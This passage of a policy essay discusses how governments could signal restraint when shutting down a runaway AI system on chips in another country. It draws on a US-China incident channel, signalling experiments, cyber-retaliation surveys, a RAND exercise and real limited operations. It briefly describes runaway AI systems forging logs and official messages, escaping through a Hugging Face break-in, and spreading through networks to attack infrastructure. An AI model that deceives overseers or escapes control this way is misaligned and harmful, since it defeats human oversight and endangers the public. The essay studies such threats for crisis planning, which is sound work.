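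A system that can falsify an operator's logs might also be able to forge a convincing message from the acting state to the host, perhaps one that withdraws the warning or announces an attack. Instead of relying on telephone numbers from a public website, the two governments need to set up a line and a means of authentication before the emergency, on equipment that the runaway system is unlikely to have reached.

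### The American–Chinese incident channel

The United States and China may be building such a line. In September 2026, security experts from both countries warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. About a week later, after a three-day summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

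The governments do not yet use the same name for what the channel covers. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement as referring to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence, and the Chinese State Council's as referring to "AI incidents". A duty officer who took the American term literally might hesitate to report a system that was dangerous and badly out of control but not superintelligent, though the difference in terms may be only a matter of taste.

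On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, or what either side should do after one (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On November 18, Al-Sayed still asked whether that week's talks would make progress on setting up the channel (*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, 2026).

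The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

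For an emergency shutdown, the biggest gap may be in which events the alerts cover. Bessent spoke of each government warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover an American model that had escaped into China, but not clearly an American warning about a Chinese model or the message "we have just switched off 3,000 chips in your country". In a broader agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of accidents with their own nuclear weapons and of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. Under a similar rule for AI, the acting state would report the shutdown, and the host would report any strange outage before drawing conclusions from it.

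Al-Sayed examines another Cold War model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that followed a 1987 agreement between Washington and Moscow. Their staff work around the clock and exchange short messages in fixed formats, mostly notifications under arms control treaties. Al-Sayed thinks this format could push governments to work out the technical and procedural details of AI incidents. But the centres pass on what governments know about their own weapons, whereas private companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI. During the July escape, OpenAI took nine days to connect its own models with the break-in at Hugging Face, and until then American officials would have had nothing to send Beijing, even over a perfect line. The channel will need rules that make companies report quickly to their own governments.

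Fixed formats would also help the host respond faster. If both governments had agreed on the ten lines of the model statement and tested the translations, the officer who received one at 2:05 would know where to find the deadline and would see at once if it was missing. Officials could send someone to look at cabinet 201 instead of spending those minutes working out what a foreign lawyer meant by "temporary". Each side could also rehearse with the form, so that the night staff would already know it when the first real message arrived.

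An attacker could fill in the form too, but agreed wording would leave less room for reassuring phrases that commit it to nothing. The attacker would have to name cabinets that the host could inspect and a time that the host could hold it to, or leave blank a field that both governments had promised to fill in.

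## How do governments and publics read attempts at restraint?

Officers in the host state could receive a correctly completed form and still not believe it. Political scientists have studied such disbelief with surveys and crisis games. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on an emergency AI shutdown, so the evidence comes from other scenarios, such as a nuclear deal or an attack on a power plant. Most participants were ordinary Americans, whereas in a real shutdown a foreign cabinet would make the decision, possibly in the middle of the night.

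### Who believes a costly gesture?

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs. Some participants, the senders, could pay a cost to show that they were determined, and others, the receivers, then decided whether to give way. Quek randomly made some senders more determined, and they were more likely to pay, as the theory of costly signals predicts. But the receivers did not give way as the senders expected, which Quek calls a sender-receiver gap.

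The same gap could easily arise between an acting state and the host. The acting state's staff may have spent two days identifying the right 94 cabinets, and they will remember the work. The host's officers will see 94 dark cabinets and won't know how much effort the search took. Quek tested threats, so the result may not apply to reassurance, but there is little reason to expect frightened officials to give a foreign state more credit for its effort than players in a game did.

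People also seem to believe signs of hostility more readily than signs of conciliation. Kim's *Quick on the Draw* (2022) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as believable evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

A host with this bias would update unevenly. In the earlier calculation, the first three signs of restraint, allowing for overlap, multiplied the odds of a safety operation by about 3.2, which raised the host's belief from 10% to 26%. If its officials give reassuring evidence only half its proper weight, which means taking the square root of the ratio, the odds rise by a factor of 1.8 and the belief reaches only 17%. If they then give full weight to an equally strong bad sign, the belief falls to 6%, while an unbiased host would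 return to 10%.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, found that the discount depends on the audience. They ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people most likely to change their minds about Iran were those who needed reassurance least, so the costly signal widened the public's disagreement.

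Some of this widening could happen without any bias. If a trusting minister starts at 50% and a suspicious general at 10%, the same ratio of 3.2 takes them to 76% and 26%, so the gap grows from 40 points to 50. If the general also discounts the evidence, the gap grows to 59. A reassuring briefing could therefore leave a host government more divided than before. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a state has to know something about its audience's outlook before it can signal successfully. This is a reason for an acting state to let the suspicious general choose which cabinets to restart and which records to examine, because people find it harder to dismiss a test they picked themselves.

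Officials might judge signals better than the public does. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a foreign state look more determined to them and to the Israeli public. How much the signals moved each politician depended on his or her general views on foreign policy, and much less on military or political experience. This is more encouraging than Quek's result, possibly because Quek's participants had to decide whether to give way, while the politicians only had to assess a signal. However, this study too concerns signals of determination rather than restraint. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers react to an adversary's reassurances, argues that the theory of costly signals cannot explain why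 they believe some and not others.

### Do people forgive an outage more easily than a bomb?

People seem less eager to avenge a disconnection than an air strike. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider showed almost 1,100 Americans, recruited online, a description of an attack on the country's infrastructure. In the nine versions shown in slides published by NSI (2018), the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear weapons against a power plant, and the result was economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. The researchers' summary for Good Authority, a political science website, reports that 42% of respondents supported air strikes in return when a cyberattack had killed thousands of people, compared with 55% when a conventional attack had done the same harm and 62% when a nuclear attack had.

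The weapon made a difference of 13 points between cyber and conventional attacks, even with the same number of dead. Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans had never experienced a deadly cyberattack and may have been unable to imagine one. They also suggest that the attacker is harder to identify, and that the harm from a failed power grid comes days later, without a visible explosion. An acting state that telephones at 2:05 to say "we did this" gives up whatever protection it would have had from being hard to identify.

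Limiting the size of an attack may do less to reduce support for retaliation than a designer would hope. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the weapon, the damage and the attack's covertness, meaning how certain the victim was of the attacker's identity and how long it took to find out. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and covertness had the largest effect. If a host's public reacts in the same way, shrinking the outage from 20,000 chips to 3,000 would do little to calm it. But other researchers disagree about scale. Earlier surveys that Hedgecock and Sukin review found support for retaliation when a cyberattack caused casualties and a preference for restraint when it interfered with an election. An outage that hurts nobody is probably closer to the election case.

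*Cyberattacks and public opinion*, by Ryan Shandler and collaborators, looks more closely at uncertainty, using the choices of 2,025 Americans among hypothetical attacks and responses. The less certain respondents were about who had attacked, the less they supported retaliation. But they were more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to friendly countries than to rivals, and when the evidence was unclear, they fell back on what they already believed about the suspected country. Some suspected attacks never happened. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) mentions a supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant that was really an employee's mistake.

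### Would it be safer to say nothing?

These results suggest that if people retaliate less when they are unsure whom to blame, the acting state might do better to switch off the chips and say nothing than to issue the model statement.

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), which surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Most of them will soon be officers. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed one, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose a response from a list that included doing nothing, sanctions, cyber operations, and, at the most severe end, a physical attack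 on a state.

Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical force, or from insurgents to the state behind them. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5.0% after an armed attack. Part of the difference comes from the list of possible responses, because a cadet who has just read about an armed attack by the Iranian army has nothing more severe to choose. For attacks by Iran-backed insurgents, the researchers calculated that random choices would have produced escalation in 43% of cyber cases and 29% of armed ones, a gap of 14 points. The actual figures were 54% and 9%, a gap of 45 points, so the list doesn't explain most of the gap.

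The cadets responded more mildly to deniable attacks, though. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27% of cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran, only 7% did, even though 71% of the cadets in that group thought the ties were strong. The most common word stem in the cadets' explanations of their choices was the one for "proportional". They wanted to deter another attack without starting a war, and one wrote that "to do nothing lets them think it's okay to do it again".

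A state that hides behind someone else may therefore provoke retaliation more often but suffer less from it. Despite that possible advantage, routing a shutdown through a company or an anonymous group would be a poor choice, because a state that denies the operation can't send the host a test for the runaway system, name an end time or invite an observer. Silence would also protect the state least against a rival, from which it has most to fear. About a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force, a large enough share to make retaliation a serious risk.

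The experiment leaves the main question open. Sukin and Hedgecock varied who attacked and how, but no attacker in their scenarios admitted responsibility and explained why it attacked. The cadets were also responding to casualties. Nobody has asked a similar group how they would respond to an outage that caused no casualties and came with a signed explanation.

### The same outage in a calm week and in a crisis

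People usually chose caution in a crisis game and a survey from 2018. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports that about 52% of the 800 Americans surveyed chose to de-escalate, while 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18% an offensive one. Players who took Beijing's role in the game tended to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby other governments. A host that behaved like this would spend the first hours looking for information, when a cabinet number and a working test would be most useful.

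In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation, and they warn against generalising from calm periods. In relative peace, or when both sides badly want to limit a conflict, such operations can release pressure. States find them less threatening because they kill nobody, are temporary and are hidden from view. When crises are frequent, states become bolder in cyberspace and less willing to dismiss an attack as a release of pressure. In the most dangerous case, war already seems likely and each side has a reason to attack the other's computers before the fighting starts.

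A reversible disconnection is temporary and kills nobody if it goes well, so observers could read it as a way to release pressure when tensions are low. During a confrontation, the same properties would fit the opening move of a war. The acting state usually can't choose its moment, because it can't leave a runaway system running until tensions ease. It can, however, prepare a separate plan for periods of high tension, with earlier calls to the defence ministry and a stricter rule about warning systems.

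In *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises* (2022), Erica and Shawn Lonergan made the optimistic case that a cyber operation can itself be a conciliatory signal, because it lets a government respond to an affront without the deaths and publicity of an air strike. The crisis of June 2019 is a favorable example. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump approved air strikes but called them off. American forces instead carried out a cyberattack on a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Iran played down the damage, and the two countries did not go to war that summer.

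Iran's leaders had every reason to expect bombs that week, so a damaged database was a relief. The host of a runaway AI system expects no attack, so it compares the outage with an ordinary night. An operation that looks mild as an answer to a provocation can look like aggression when there was no provocation, so the Lonergans' argument is less reassuring to an acting state than it first seems. The argument applies better if the host already knows about the runaway system and fears something worse, such as a missile strike on the building.

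### The RAND exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing this subject. It describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who played senior American officials advising the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

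In the first half, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's networks.

The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They recognised that these plans were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the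 Taiwan Strait and ask for its close cooperation in the same week.

A host government's engineers might need to help the acting state find copies of the AI just when the host's generals want to cut every connection to that state. A wrong guess about the acting state's intent in the first hours would waste time and could damage the cooperation that the emergency requires.

Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, and one was to isolate data centres that might be compromised. An acting state could therefore ask a suspicious host to isolate particular cabinets, which the host might sensibly do anyway, before deciding whether to trust the acting state. That is an easier request than asking for trust first. But the players doubted that their own government could carry out a targeted shutdown, even at home. They wanted to know which systems they could switch off without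 switching off everything, and said the government would need help from the companies that build and run them, including foreign ones.

Smith and colleagues found in all four runs that fear of a follow-up attack pushed players towards harsher responses. A host that expects an attack to follow will find it hard to hold back, however mild the first step was. The finding supports putting a checkable statement about the acting state's armed forces near the top of any message.

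The exercises have clear limits as evidence. RAND's staff took notes on discussions and did not measure how far any fact changed anyone's mind. The scenario involved a disaster with deaths on American soil, and no foreign government had claimed to be helping. Every player was on the American side, so nobody played a minister in another country who has just learned that Washington has switched off 3,000 chips there and wants to talk. An exercise with that role would take only two hours and a dozen people. One group could see the model statement and another only the outage.

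### Real operations with declared limits

Unlike survey respondents, governments that carry out real operations face the consequences. The five cases below all involved some claim that the action was limited or protective, but none involved shutting down a foreign data centre to stop an AI.

| Operation | What the state limited | What it said | How others reacted | Another explanation for the reaction |
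|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retadup clean-up, 2019 | It removed one criminal program and left the computers running | It explained afterwards | No prominent protest from a government | Most owners noticed nothing |
| Emotet clean-up, 2021 | The same, with a removal date | Police forces announced it jointly | No prominent protest from a government | Many governments wanted the program gone |
| India's strikes on Pakistan, May 2025 | It hit nine sites and, by its own account, no military ones | It called the strikes non-escalatory | Pakistan fought back | People died, and the two countries are old enemies |
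| Iran's strike on Al Udeid, June 2025 | It fired a few missiles at one base | It gave warning | The United States held back, while Qatar protested | Both sides wanted the fighting to end |
| American order to Anthropic, June 2026 | It covered two AI models, but every foreign user | It acted over a security flaw | Allies asked for guaranteed access | They depend on American technology |

Governments and publics can respond quietly because they consented, did not know what had happened or were exhausted, as easily as because the signal was well designed. The cases are therefore more useful for showing where restraint failed to reassure, or which audience it failed to reach, than for showing that a signal worked.

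### Two clean-ups that caused little trouble

In July 2019, French gendarmes working with the security company Avast took over the server that controlled Retadup, a malicious program that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. When an infected machine next contacted the server, it received a reply that made the program delete itself. By late August, this had removed Retadup from more than 850,000 computers. Most were in Latin America, so French police had changed the software running on hundreds of thousands of machines in countries whose governments had not asked them to.

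Lawyers have debated whether this breached those countries' sovereignty, but it caused no diplomatic crisis. The operation shows that states can tolerate a foreign government's interference with computers on their soil, at least when it makes the computers work better. An emergency shutdown, by contrast, cuts off customers' service immediately, and any benefit to them comes later. Retadup also had no defenders, whereas the system on the 3,000 chips may be a company's most valuable product.

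The 2021 police operation against Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into computers and install other malware, had an end date. In January, police from eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Ukraine, took over Emotet's servers. The German federal police then sent infected machines a file that cut their link to the criminals and would uninstall Emotet on April 25. The delay gave owners and investigators time to look for anything else the criminals had installed. The FBI told authorities in more than 50 countries about compromised servers on their territory.

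Outside researchers found the date in the file within hours but first read it as March 25 instead of April 25, because the code counted months from zero. The mistake did no harm. But if the host's engineers had to work out from code when a shutdown would end, a similar error could make an honest state appear to break its promise. That is a reason to give the date in plain words, with the time zone.

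The Emotet takedown was closer to a consented shutdown than an unannounced one, because police in the countries that hosted the most important servers were partners in the operation. Its smooth reception is better evidence for the value of preparing with other governments than for the value of any of the limits the police chose.

### India spares the bases, for a day

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on May 7, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure. It immediately said that it had hit no Pakistani military facilities and had shown considerable restraint in choosing its targets.

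The limit was the kind that Schelling recommended, simple and easy for the other side to check. Pakistan's generals could see that their bases were intact, but this did not persuade them to leave the strikes unanswered. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians, called them an act of war and claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft. By May 8, India was hitting air defence sites, which it said was a response to Pakistani drones and missiles. On May 10, each country attacked the other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

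So India's limit lasted about a day. It may still have done some good, since nobody knows how Pakistan would have reacted if the first missiles had hit its air bases, and both governments stopped after four days. But Pakistan was responding to deaths on its territory, and it was little consolation that there weren't more. Similarly, if a shutdown interrupts a hospital, the acting state should expect people to talk about the hospital rather than the 2,000 army chips still running.

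India's defence attaché in Indonesia said in June that the air force had lost aircraft because India's political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military sites and air defences. The Indian embassy replied that the press had quoted the remarks out of context. If the attaché was right, India lost aircraft because it tried to signal restraint, and Pakistan still did not accept the signal as a reason to hold back. Quek found roughly the same gap between sender and receiver among players in a game.

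### A warned base and an angry host

On June 22, 2025, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. The next day, after warning that an attack was coming, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, a large American air base in Qatar. The United States had already moved aircraft off the base, and nobody was hurt. Iran said it had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs, and that the base was far from residential areas. Trump called the response very weak and thanked Iran for the early notice. Within hours he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

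Iran's missile strike on the American air base at Al Udeid in June 2025 is probably the clearest recent success for a limited strike with a warning. Like the US cyberattack on Iran in 2019, it came when the other side expected worse. Iran also fired 14 missiles, matching the number of bombs the United States had dropped on its nuclear sites, which gave the Americans an obvious reason for the limit. A state shutting down a runaway AI system in another country could likewise tie the number of chips it disconnects to the number on which the host country's engineers can find the system.

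Qatar reacted quite differently. Although it had closed its airspace shortly before the attack, it condemned the strike as a flagrant violation of its sovereignty and reserved the right to respond. Iran's president expressed regret to the emir the next day. Qatar's position is closer to a host state's than America's was, because the missiles hit its territory and it had no part in the quarrel. It benefited from every precaution Iran took and was still furious. Its response stayed diplomatic, which an acting state might count as a good result, but Qatar had good relations with Iran and no reason to think it was the real target.

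The strike also did more damage than early accounts suggested. Satellite images later showed damage to a dome that housed communications equipment, and the Pentagon confirmed that a missile had hit it. By then the ceasefire was in place, though the calm lasted only until the war of 2026. If the news had reached Washington in the first hour, officials might have wondered whether Iran was trying to cut off the base before a larger attack.

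### Europe and the American off switch

The June 2026 case shows how allies read a sudden loss of AI, although it involved no attack. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those at allied institutions, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its most capable models. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone. Somebody had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards, and officials feared serious cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the order as the first time the government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. The government later reversed the order.

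The stated reason was safety, and few Europeans can have thought they were under attack, but some worried about dependence. Leaders in the Group of Seven reportedly discussed a channel to restore access for vetted allies and companies, and EU officials later made a similar request. The European Commission was already considering the wider problem of dependence. That June, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented a package of proposals intended partly to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The package would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work.

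This suggests that an acting state could convince a host of its good motives and still lose the host's trust. Even if a host government accepts that the emergency was real, it may remove the remote controls that made a gentle shutdown possible, which would leave cruder methods for the next emergency. The surveys and games measure whether people want to retaliate, so they would not detect this response.

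The order's breadth made it worse, since it named no particular user or misuse. Chavez argues that a government restricting a whole model should have to justify the scope and choose the narrowest restriction that deals with the danger. Chavez would also require notice in ordinary cases, a narrowly defined fast track for emergencies, and continued service for essential public functions such as health care. These proposals come from an essay, and the Europeans' reactions come from a few officials, but the proposals closely resemble the limits a host would look for during a shutdown.

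Chavez also gives an example of a government that permanently gave up an off switch. The United States used to deliberately degrade the civilian signal from its GPS satellites. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that ability, so foreign users no longer have to guess whether Washington will degrade the signal. For cloud and AI services, the closest equivalent is a promise to the United Arab Emirates that it can keep buying American chips while it follows the agreed security terms. American officials have called that promise "ironclad", but it isn't law, and a later administration could withdraw it.
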